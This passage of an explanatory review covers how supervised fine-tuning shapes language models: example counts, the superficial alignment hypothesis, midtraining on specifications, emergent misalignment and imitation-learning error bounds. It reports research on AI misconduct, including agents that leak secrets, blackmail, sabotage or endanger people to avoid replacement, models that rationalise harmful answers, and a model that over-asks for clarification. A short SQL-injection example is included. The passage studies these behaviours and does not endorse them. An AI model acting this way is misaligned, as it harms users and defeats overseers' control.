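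The training did little damage to the model's other abilities. On most of 18 tests of arithmetic, language and trivia, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the base model's. The largest change was in six-digit addition, where accuracy fell from 78.6% to 76.6%.

Only six of the 40 test questions resembled a training question, so the model had generalised from the examples. Solaiman and Dennison suspect that it was drawing on pretraining text that already expressed similar views. If so, the method would work less well for a culture that is poorly represented in that text.

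In small trials on the largest model, used to choose the number of examples, punctuation, answer length and the tendency to answer the question all mostly stopped improving at around 60 examples. These are matters of form, so the trials do not establish 60 as the minimum for teaching a set of values.

### LIMA: 1,000 answers

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, started from LLaMA 65B and used no preference training. They wanted varied prompts with answers in a consistent style, and took them from several places:

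- 400 questions and answers came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The researchers kept only highly rated answers and filtered out those that were very short, very long or in the first person.
- 200 were wikiHow articles, with the title as the prompt.
- 150 were stories from a Reddit writing forum.
- 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks.
- The researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

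Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other chatbots on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model with preference training, so they preferred GPT-4's answer in the other 57% of its comparisons. All of these models are now obsolete.

The comparison with Alpaca is better evidence about the number of examples needed, because the researchers trained both models from LLaMA 65B. Judges tended to prefer LIMA, although Alpaca had 52 times as many demonstrations. LIMA may have had some advantage on the 300 test prompts, because members of the research team wrote 230 of them and had talked a good deal with the colleagues who wrote training prompts.

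In a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zhou and colleagues increased the number of Stack Exchange training examples up to 16-fold, and the quality of the model's answers did not improve. ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 6 for helpfulness, but its instructions reserved the top grade for answers that were easy to read because they used headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model can learn to format answers this way from a few examples, so the result is weak evidence about whether more data would have made the answers more accurate.

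Zhou and colleagues explained LIMA's success with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style or format to use with users. If this is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough.

### Which tokens change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested the hypothesis by comparing chatbots with their base models one token at a time. A Llama 2 chat model answered 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen.

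The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The tokens it ranked lower were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". The base model would also have chosen most of the words that carried the facts of an answer. The two models differed most near the start of an answer.

This is good evidence that the base model already had the facts, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes little, because the base model was always continuing an answer that the chat model had begun. A few tokens can also determine the whole reply, such as the "sorry" at the start of a refusal.

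Lin and colleagues' second experiment avoids this problem. They gave base models a general instruction and three fixed, carefully styled examples, without fine-tuning. On a varied set of 1,000 instructions, the prompted models matched or beat Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model. In OpenAI's earlier tests, the SFT version of GPT-3 had beaten GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, so the newer base models probably needed less help to act as assistants.

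### Imitating a stronger model

If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, training on a better model's answers should make a model sound better without making it know more. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found almost exactly this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), when they trained GPT-2 and LLaMA models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

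The imitation models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained version did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT used a list 83% of the time. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than their base models.

The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

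| Training | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| About 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow training set closed more than half of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Some of these changes may reflect format, because the test requires an exact match and can mark a correct answer wrong if it is in a chatty sentence. Practice with short answers would help the model avoid this even if it learned no new facts.

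Gudibande and colleagues agree that pretraining is the main source of a model's abilities, so their results support much of the hypothesis. The results cast more doubt on LIMA's evaluation, which also relied on crowd workers. If raters miss errors in confident, well-organised answers, their approval doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough for accuracy.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used objective tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. In Llama and Mistral models of several sizes, performance rose as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples. In its simplest form, this means

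score = a × Nᵇ

where N is the number of examples, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. If b were 0.1, doubling the examples would raise the score by about 7%, whether from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Each further gain costs more than the last, but there is no point at which the examples stop helping. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an over-simplification.

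### Newer tests on reasoning

Part of this disagreement arises because the hypothesis doesn't specify how good a model has to become or how small a change counts as superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced it with something measurable by looking for the shortest computer program that could bring a given model up to a given score. The program's length includes any examples, prompts or new parameters, but not the original model.

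Without help, the tested pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 150 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. Programs this small could hardly teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining.

Reaching a model's best score can take a much larger program. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, stopped improving on GSM8K only when the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the whole model and so enough to replace every parameter. After the model's full fine-tuning and preference training, a very short program came close to its best score. Some of that training used GSM8K's own practice problems, which probably made the difference look larger.

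On this evidence, the hypothesis describes well how a model gets from poor to fairly good, but not how it reaches its best performance. Vergara-Browne and colleagues report the whole range of lengths and scores rather than choosing a cutoff.

Models trained to reason at length may need deeper changes. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) repeated Lin and colleagues' comparison with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and several much smaller models. The tokens on which they disagreed were again mostly stylistic, such as "wait" and "perhaps". Disagreement between an ordinary chatbot and its base model fell as the answer went on, but between the reasoning model and small non-reasoning models it fell to about 20% of tokens, then rose to about 30% and stayed there.

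Model size can't fully explain this, because a small reasoning model trained on similar data agreed closely with the large one throughout. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction following. But "wait" is stylistic only in a narrow sense, because it can lead the model to check its work and change the answer.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce the number of demonstrations a model needs for reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on different examples before training it with rewards for correct answers to GSM8K questions. Some of the examples were three-line sums with wrong answers, such as 655 + 115 = 26. These showed the model where to put its reasoning and its answer, but not how to solve a problem.

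| Examples before reinforcement learning | Test questions solved afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 35.0% |
| The full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.7% |
| Eight three-line sums, all correct | 60.9% |
| Eight three-line sums, all wrong | 69.3% |

A question counts as solved if either of two attempts is right. Wrong sums are unlikely to teach better than correct ones, so the gap between the last two rows probably comes from chance differences between training runs. Still, nearly all the other sets of three-line sums, correct or wrong, also beat the full solutions, possibly because long training on model solutions leaves less room to discover other methods.

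Eight examples were enough only because the model then practised on 7,473 problems whose answers a computer could check. The experiment also covered only one small model and one kind of mathematics. It does not show that eight examples are enough for medical advice, where no simple program can check whether an answer is right.

### Passes, learning rate and variety

A developer can train a model on the same demonstrations many times, and each complete run through them is called a pass, or epoch. Within a pass, the training program repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes the loss and updates the model's parameters. The learning rate determines how far each update moves them. The number of passes, batch size and learning rate varied even more than the number of examples.

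| Model | Examples | Passes | Examples per update | Updates | Starting learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 with PALMS, 175B | 80 | 2 | 4 | 40 | 0.000002 |
| LIMA, 65B | 1,000 | 15 | 32 | About 470 | 0.00001 |
| InstructGPT's SFT model, 175B | 12,725 | 16 | 8 | About 25,000 | 0.000005 |

PALMS changed GPT-3's behaviour with 40 small updates. A higher learning rate or more passes would have changed the model further, but it might have started to memorise the examples because there were so few. Solaiman and Dennison also used lower learning rates for larger models, and the largest model's rate was a tenth of the smallest's.

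InstructGPT's SFT model began to overfit after one pass through the training examples, yet people preferred its answers after sixteen passes. Both results make sense because the loss used to detect overfitting measures the probability the model gives to one particular answer, while the judges see only what the model writes. Most questions have many good answers, and a model can get better at producing one of them while giving less probability to the others.

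Suppose a held-out demonstration contains two important tokens. The first is where the model either starts to answer or asks another question. The second is the word "large", at a point where the model would rather write "big". With invented probabilities:

| | After 1 pass | After 16 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of starting to answer | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Probability of "large" | 0.30 | 0.03 |
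| Total loss on the two tokens | 1.71 | 3.56 |

The model now answers the question 95% of the time instead of 60%, even though the loss has doubled, which looks like serious overfitting. The user doesn't care that the model writes "big".

Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with LIMA. As training continued, the model's loss on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose while ChatGPT's grades for its answers improved. They therefore ignored the loss and chose a version from between the fifth and tenth passes through the training data by reading answers to 50 prompts. OpenAI used its reward model to choose between versions of InstructGPT's SFT model.

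Extra passes can still cause harm that judges overlook, such as the loss of accuracy Gekhman and colleagues found. A developer who adds passes because people like the answers should also test whether those answers are true.

The benefit of additional examples depends partly on their variety. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers and another on 2,000 wikiHow articles. Both sets were well written, but every wikiHow prompt was a "how to" question. The Stack Exchange model got significantly higher grades, although the two sources also differ in other ways. A model trained on unfiltered Stack Exchange answers scored about half a point lower than the filtered version on the six-point scale. A developer with money for another thousand examples should probably pay for new kinds of prompt and careful editing before buying more examples like the existing ones.

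### What a few examples can change

A few examples can bring out behaviour that the base model is already close to producing. LIMA's original training set contained only single-exchange conversations, and the model failed to follow a prompt within three exchanges in six out of ten test conversations. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 dialogues to the training set and retrained the model. Failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%.

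Six examples with unusual formats, such as a product page with set headings, had a similar effect. The model could then write a marketing plan with the sections a user had asked for, although its training data contained no marketing plans. Explaining a developer's specification to the model before fine-tuning can further reduce the number of examples needed.

A small set of examples is less able to make good behaviour reliable. LIMA's training data included only 13 refusals, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. The model could refuse an openly improper request, such as one for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to miss harm that the user only implied. Zhou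 and colleagues also warn that an unlucky choice of tokens or a hostile prompt could often produce a weak answer.

A few examples also can't supply broad knowledge that the base model lacks. Gudibande and colleagues got steady improvements on factual and coding tests by moving to a larger base model instead of adding conversations. Their results on short factual questions suggest that several thousand well-chosen examples may be worth buying for a narrow subject. A developer who wants knowledge across many subjects would do better to start with a stronger base model.

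## What the model generalises from the examples

No set of demonstrations covers every request, so developers rely on a model to generalise from them. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could follow instructions in French, although nearly all its demonstrations were in English. For example, it followed a French request for a story about a frog, which GPT-3 had failed to do. Even though few of its demonstrations involved code, it also answered questions about code more reliably than GPT-3.

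According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), fine-tuning in English tended to carry over to many other languages. But it could fail in languages with little text online, or on text in base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits.

The English demonstrations can't by themselves explain why the model also followed instructions in French. A model that follows instructions in any language and one that follows them only in English could give identical answers to English prompts, and so have the same loss on the English demonstrations. Researchers call demonstrations underspecified when more than one rule fits them. Which rule the model learns then depends on something else, such as what it learned in pretraining.

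*Generalization Analogies* (2023) describes two rules that instruction data often fail to distinguish: following the user's instructions and imitating an agreeable person. Both lead to a polite answer about the moon landing. They can lead to different answers when a novelist asks for the harshest possible review of their own book, because an agreeable person might soften it.

### Learning too broad a rule

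A model can learn the wrong rule from examples that are all sensible. Interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind wanted the Gemini 3 Flash model to show what they called appropriate agency, so they generated examples in which it asked for clarification of vague requests. The trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?"

The researchers think that a dataset full of "if X, then Y" examples can teach a model to always do Y. If every training prompt is vague, a model that always asks for clarification has the same loss as one that asks only when it needs to. Adding clear questions with direct answers gives the first model a higher loss. Suppose the right answer to a clear question is "2". A model that usually asks for clarification might give "2" a probability of 0.01, for a loss of 4.61, while a model that gives it a probability of 0.95 has a loss of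 0.05. For the same reason, pairing harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes helps teach a model to refuse only the harmful ones.

Habits of style also spread this way. More than a fifth of the researchers' model-written examples opened by validating the user's feelings, and more than a fifth opened with direct agreement or disagreement. The researchers removed the examples with either pattern and retrained the model. Openings that validated feelings fell from 26% of the model's answers to 20%, and direct openings fell from 52% to 41%, so both habits must have had other sources too. The model's score on a test of whether it would endorse a user's delusions hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that score would have missed the change in style.

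### Same examples, different values

When the examples fit more than one rule, a developer can try to influence which one the model learns by training it on other text first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a deliberately trivial set of examples about cheese.

1. They wrote two model specifications. Both contained the same cheese preferences, but one explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for things associated with America.
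2. They generated a varied collection of documents discussing each specification, and trained a separate copy of the Llama 3.1 8B base model on each collection. They call this stage midtraining because it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.
3. They fine-tuned both models on the same chats, in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.
4. They tested both models on subjects that the chats had not covered.

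The first model's answers consistently favoured cheaper and more accessible options in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second model's answers were more pro-American on economic and cultural questions. The fine-tuning data were identical, so the difference must have come from the documents.

Both the documents and the cheese chats contributed to the values the model showed. When the researchers trained further models on the documents and general instruction data, without the cheese chats, these models showed the values less strongly. The chats' effect depended on the explanation the model had already read. An earlier paper, *Tell, don't show* (2023), also found that written statements influence how a model generalises. Its experiment combined descriptions of a pattern with demonstrations in which a chatbot declined questions about body parts and answered questions about objects.

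### From conversations to agents

Li, Wichers and colleagues then applied the method to a more serious problem. In their test, the model works as a company's email agent and can read and send messages by itself. It receives information that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by leaking confidential information or putting an employee in danger. Researchers call such harmful actions agentic misalignment.

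The specification for this experiment discussed how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why an agent with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that good ends justify harmful means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations with one question and one answer, very unlike the test. The table shows how often the models took harmful actions.

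| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written-out reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is a strong baseline based on deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method. Training on documents and then on demonstrations without written-out reasoning also beat this baseline on both models. Neither the documents nor the demonstrations alone came close to the combined result.

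The researchers also varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer demonstrations to reach a similar result. Qwen3 needed about 60 times fewer when the demonstrations contained no reasoning, and about 10 times fewer when they did. These figures leave out the 41 million tokens of documents, so they measure the saving in demonstrations, not in total training.

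With enough demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 showed almost no misalignment even without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that their method might therefore add little for developers who do a lot of reasoning training. By that point, the test was too easy to show any remaining difference.

Google DeepMind used the same approach on Gemini, and the results partly support it. Demonstrations improved the model's behaviour on all four tests of situations unlike the training data. Documents helped on most of these tests, often adding to the improvement from demonstrations. But the researchers worked for many weeks without a positive result, and early versions became much less capable. Some models could also list the desired traits long before they showed them reliably in conversation.

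OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a largely negative result for a related method. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 stories, articles and other documents in which AI systems chose well, and another on the same number in which they chose badly. Both models then received reasoning training. As expected, the first model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. On tests of agents, both models performed about as well as a third model trained on neither set.

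This is less of a contradiction than it looks. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the models saw no demonstrations of good conduct for the documents to explain. Documents alone had not worked well for Li, Wichers and colleagues either. OpenAI's documents were also fictional scenarios that did not discuss a specification. OpenAI's result does count against the hope that stories about well-behaved AI will keep a model well behaved whatever training comes next.

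### Correct conduct and the reasons for it

Demonstrations can also include the explanation. Anthropic's researchers tried this when Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in tests that gave it a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude generate situations much like the tests and kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the assistant did not misbehave. Supervised fine-tuning on these transcripts reduced the average rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

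The researchers then generated the answers again with extra instructions in the system prompt. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about its role, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training and again kept only transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. In the new answers, the assistant discussed its ethical obligations more often, whereas in the earlier ones it might simply have ignored the temptation. Training on the new answers reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger set of 85 million tokens reduced it to about 1%.

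A third dataset, with 3 million tokens, improved the test results as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test. In these conversations, the user rather than the assistant faces the dilemma and asks for advice. For example, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. The resulting model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour, which is stronger evidence that it had learned something general.

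These examples are synthetic demonstrations, written by models. For the advice dataset, Claude generated a scenario from part of the constitution, drafted the user's message, revised it and wrote an answer. It then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit that part better. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers skipped rewriting the answer, but 2% when they skipped revising the user's message, which was within the margin of error of the full method's rate.

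The rewriting clearly mattered, but it could have changed the advice as well as the reasons for it. The earlier comparison isolates the reasons better because the assistant resisted temptation in both datasets, though the extra instructions may still have altered its tone or how much attention it gave each problem. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the number of examples doesn't explain the differences.

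Including reasons in the example answers probably helps by making some of the unintended rules fit the examples less well. Suppose an agent reads an email about a manager's affair and doesn't use it for blackmail. The agent might be respecting the manager's privacy or just ignoring emails unrelated to the task. If the agent explains that using the affair would be coercion, a model that has learned only to ignore such emails will predict the explanation badly. Rationales specific to each request seem to have reduced false refusals in a similar way.

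Reasons in a specification may work differently from reasons in an answer. Li, Wichers and colleagues compared three specifications with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced misalignment, but the explanations did more than the subrules to prevent a model from reinterpreting its rules to excuse a harmful action. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations.

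Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found no such benefit. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters, on three constitutions that shared five rules. One gave no reasons for the rules, another told the model to obey them because its constitution assigned them, and the third derived the other rules from one of them, a duty to favour America. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

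All three versions learned to give harmful answers at about the same rate. Before 92% of these answers, they produced reasoning that the rules didn't apply, in one case because a shiv was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same reinforcement learning, did so before only 34% of its harmful answers. The type of reason made little difference to how often the models produced such excuses, or to their results on other tests before and after the reinforcement learning.

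The American constitution may have been a poor test of whether explanations help. Its reason for avoiding harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That reason does little to help a model recognise harm, whereas an explanation of what a rule protects might. Khursheed and colleagues also used only one model and trained it once on each constitution. Their result still makes it hard to claim that attaching just any reason to a rule will help, and it provides no evidence that reasons keep a model following a rule when later training rewards breaking it.

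### Insecure code

The best-known case of unwelcome generalisation came from Betley, Warncke and colleagues in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. Here is an invented example of such an answer, to a request for a function that finds a user in a database:

```python
def find_user(db, name):
    return db.execute(f"SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'")
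```

The function works for ordinary names, but it pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command, so an attacker can enter a "name" that closes the quotation mark and changes the command. The answer doesn't warn about this.

After fine-tuning on examples of insecure code, GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original model rarely did. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, compared with 0% for the original, according to Nature Asia's summary of the January 2026 *Nature* paper. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice on other questions. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

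They also ran a control that kept the vulnerable code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security class. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the broad misconduct then largely disappeared. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the flawed code was enough by itself, because both models learned to write it. The datasets differed in whether the answers betrayed the user or did what the user asked.

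Other researchers have since produced the effect with many kinds of data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised Llama 3.3 70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists further cases, including training on bad medical advice and on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

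The rate of misalignment depends heavily on which questions researchers ask, so a single percentage doesn't describe the effect well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment was broad but uneven across questions.

The form of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for web documents related to the effect and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably produce emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on model-written instructions and responses based on the same content did. The two datasets differed in both authorship and format, so the comparison doesn't show that human-written text is safer. It suggests that a model can be trained on stories about villains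 without behaving like one, and that the risk is higher when the assistant's own example answers are villainous.

### Selecting a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that training on bad code can lead a model to talk of enslaving humanity because the same kind of character would write both. To predict novels, forum arguments and speeches, a base model has to learn how a wide range of people talk and behave. On their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant, so each demonstration is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

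One strict version of this idea treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × Πᵢ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, character)

Here xᵢ is the prompt and yᵢ the answer in example i, and Π is the product of the probabilities for all the examples. A character becomes more probable if it would have been likely to give the demonstrated answers. The table applies the formula to three invented characters and three examples of insecure code the user didn't ask for.

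| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing each insecure answer | Probability after three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 0.980 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Careless | 0.015 | 0.30 | 0.100 |
| Malicious | 0.005 | 0.90 | 0.898 |

The malicious character starts out very unlikely but soon dominates, along with its opinions about humanity. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, all three characters are about equally likely to provide it, so the examples favour none of them and the conscientious character's probability stays at 0.980. This matches Betley and colleagues' control experiment. Developers can use the same effect as a safeguard by rewriting training prompts to explicitly request the bad behaviour, a technique called inoculation prompting.

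The same effect also appears in harmless examples. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned to use archaic names for birds and then stated that the United States has 38 states. Both behaviours fit a Victorian naturalist, since the country had 38 states in the late nineteenth century. Another model was trained on written statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. Its training included no demonstrations of German replies, but it answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin. The cheese result fits this account too, if the documents described the Assistant's values and the chats confirmed them.

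Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers find patterns of internal activity that correspond to a trait, then strengthen or suppress them to see how the model's behaviour changes. Marks and colleagues describe work on GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" pattern with a strong influence on emergent misalignment. This pattern was also active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. In four open-weight models, Vetter and colleagues produced misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening single patterns, and returned misaligned models almost to normal by steering them in the opposite direction.

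*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* adds evidence that fine-tuning uses something already present in the model. It identified a small set of directions in a model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. Random directions served as controls, so the effect didn't come merely from disturbing the model.

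In Anthropic's tests, Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in one scenario different names and found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the name wasn't Claude. Safety training seems to have tied good behaviour partly to the character named Claude. Under another name, the model may have relied on what it had learned from stories about AI.

### What the account leaves unexplained

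Li, Dai and colleagues used 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning the model on bad examples, they measured how far its internal activity on each prompt was from its average activity on those examples. After fine-tuning, the answers were more harmful on prompts closer to the examples. This suggests that the bad examples didn't simply replace the Assistant with an evil character, which should be about as evil on any question that gives it a chance to be.

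Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning, compared with −0.07 before. A value of −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. Telling models in the system prompt to act evil had a different effect from fine-tuning them on bad examples. On a broader set of prompts, the correlation averaged −0.08 for models told to act evil and −0.75 for models fine-tuned on insecure code.

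The correlation of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. The researchers averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation, and reported the result from the layer of each model with the strongest correlation. But they found the pattern in many layers, and the contrast with models prompted to play villains is hard to dismiss.

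Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote the same bad content in different formats, for example turning false medical advice about blood donation into a function that returned the false answer. Misalignment was on average 52.5% lower in models trained on the code versions than in models trained on the advice versions. If a model infers the author's character from the content of the examples, both formats ought to cause similar misalignment, unless the model treats a function's output as weaker evidence of that character.

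Experiments on internal directions also cast doubt on the idea of one general evil character. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the misalignment direction found in that same model reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised them to 15.3%. The two datasets therefore seem to have caused partly different changes.

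A defender of the character account could answer that there are many bad characters and that a model may play one only in some settings. This is probably true, but it makes the account easier to fit to any result. Under the strict Bayesian version, thousands of examples of insecure code should leave almost no doubt that the Assistant is malicious, yet GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only about a fifth of the test questions. A saboteur who is polite most of the time would fit that result, but nobody would have known to choose that character in advance.

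Marks and colleagues also consider the strict version too strong. In one of their examples, a user writes that a coin toss will decide whether Claude's next task is a probability problem (heads) or a program for poisoning a city's water (tails). The researchers stopped the text just before the result and let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In a larger set of such tests, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's text, which wouldn't happen if fine-tuning had only changed which character speaks in the Assistant's turn.

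They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant character explains, and whether longer reinforcement learning will make it explain less. A more pressing weakness for a developer choosing examples is that the account doesn't reliably predict which character a dataset will select. Measuring the model before fine-tuning may help. Zhang and colleagues used its internal activity on the test questions to predict differences in how aligned its later answers would be, and Li, Dai and colleagues' distances do something similar. Both methods work only if the developer has already thought of the right questions.

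## Where imitation of examples breaks down

A demonstration is a good answer throughout, so during supervised fine-tuning the model always predicts the next token from a good beginning. In use, it predicts from its own earlier tokens, and some of those will be wrong. Contractors rarely write answers that go wrong and then recover, so the model has seen almost no examples of what to do once it has started to explain how to shoplift or made a mistake in the third line of a calculation.

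### How small errors compound

Robotics researchers met this problem long before chatbot developers did. Recordings of a good driver contain few examples of a car halfway off the road, so a program that learns to steer from them can make one small error and end up in a position where it is likely to make a larger one. Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on how much these errors can compound in 2010. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restated that limit and proposed a remedy in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

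Let T be the number of steps and ε the learner's average chance of a mistake per step, measured in situations that the demonstrator reaches. If a step can cost at most 1, the learner's total cost can exceed the demonstrator's by up to

T²ε

With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, that is 10.

The worst case is a learner that makes all its mistakes at the first step. An average mistake rate of 0.001 per step over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of a mistake at that step. If that mistake makes every later step wrong, the learner gets 10 steps wrong on average. If the mistakes are instead spread evenly and each still makes every later step wrong, the average is about 4.9 steps.

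The remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects corrections as well as demonstrations:

1. The learner trains on the expert's demonstrations.
2. It attempts the task by itself.
3. The expert states what they would have done in each situation the learner reached.
4. The learner trains again on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

If a learner has error rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If a mistake affects only the step on which it happens, u is 1 and the extra cost is at most 0.1, a hundredth of the earlier figure. If the expert needs five steps to recover, the limit is 0.5. If the mistake can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

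### When the quadratic cost does not arise

If ε stays fixed, a bound of T²ε allows four times as much damage when an answer doubles in length. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that ε can fall as answers get longer, so the possible damage need not grow that much.

Foster and colleagues' argument depends on the loss that SFT already uses. That loss adds up over the whole answer, so reducing it limits the chance that the model departs from the demonstrator's course at any point. Suppose a certain number of demonstrations reduces this chance to 10% for answers of 100 steps. The average error per step is then about 0.001, and the cost is at most 10, as before. If the error per step stayed at 0.001 for answers of 200 steps, the bound would be 40. On their analysis, though, the same number of demonstrations can still hold the chance of departure at 10%,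 so the cost is at most 20.

The result holds only if the model uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, and can reproduce the demonstrator exactly. The demonstrator must also always make the same choice in the same situation. People don't meet this last condition, since a contractor may write "large" one day and "big" the next. For variable demonstrators, Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is sometimes unavoidable, although it becomes linear under a condition much like recoverability. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between learner and expert. Results for text generation were similar but less clear.

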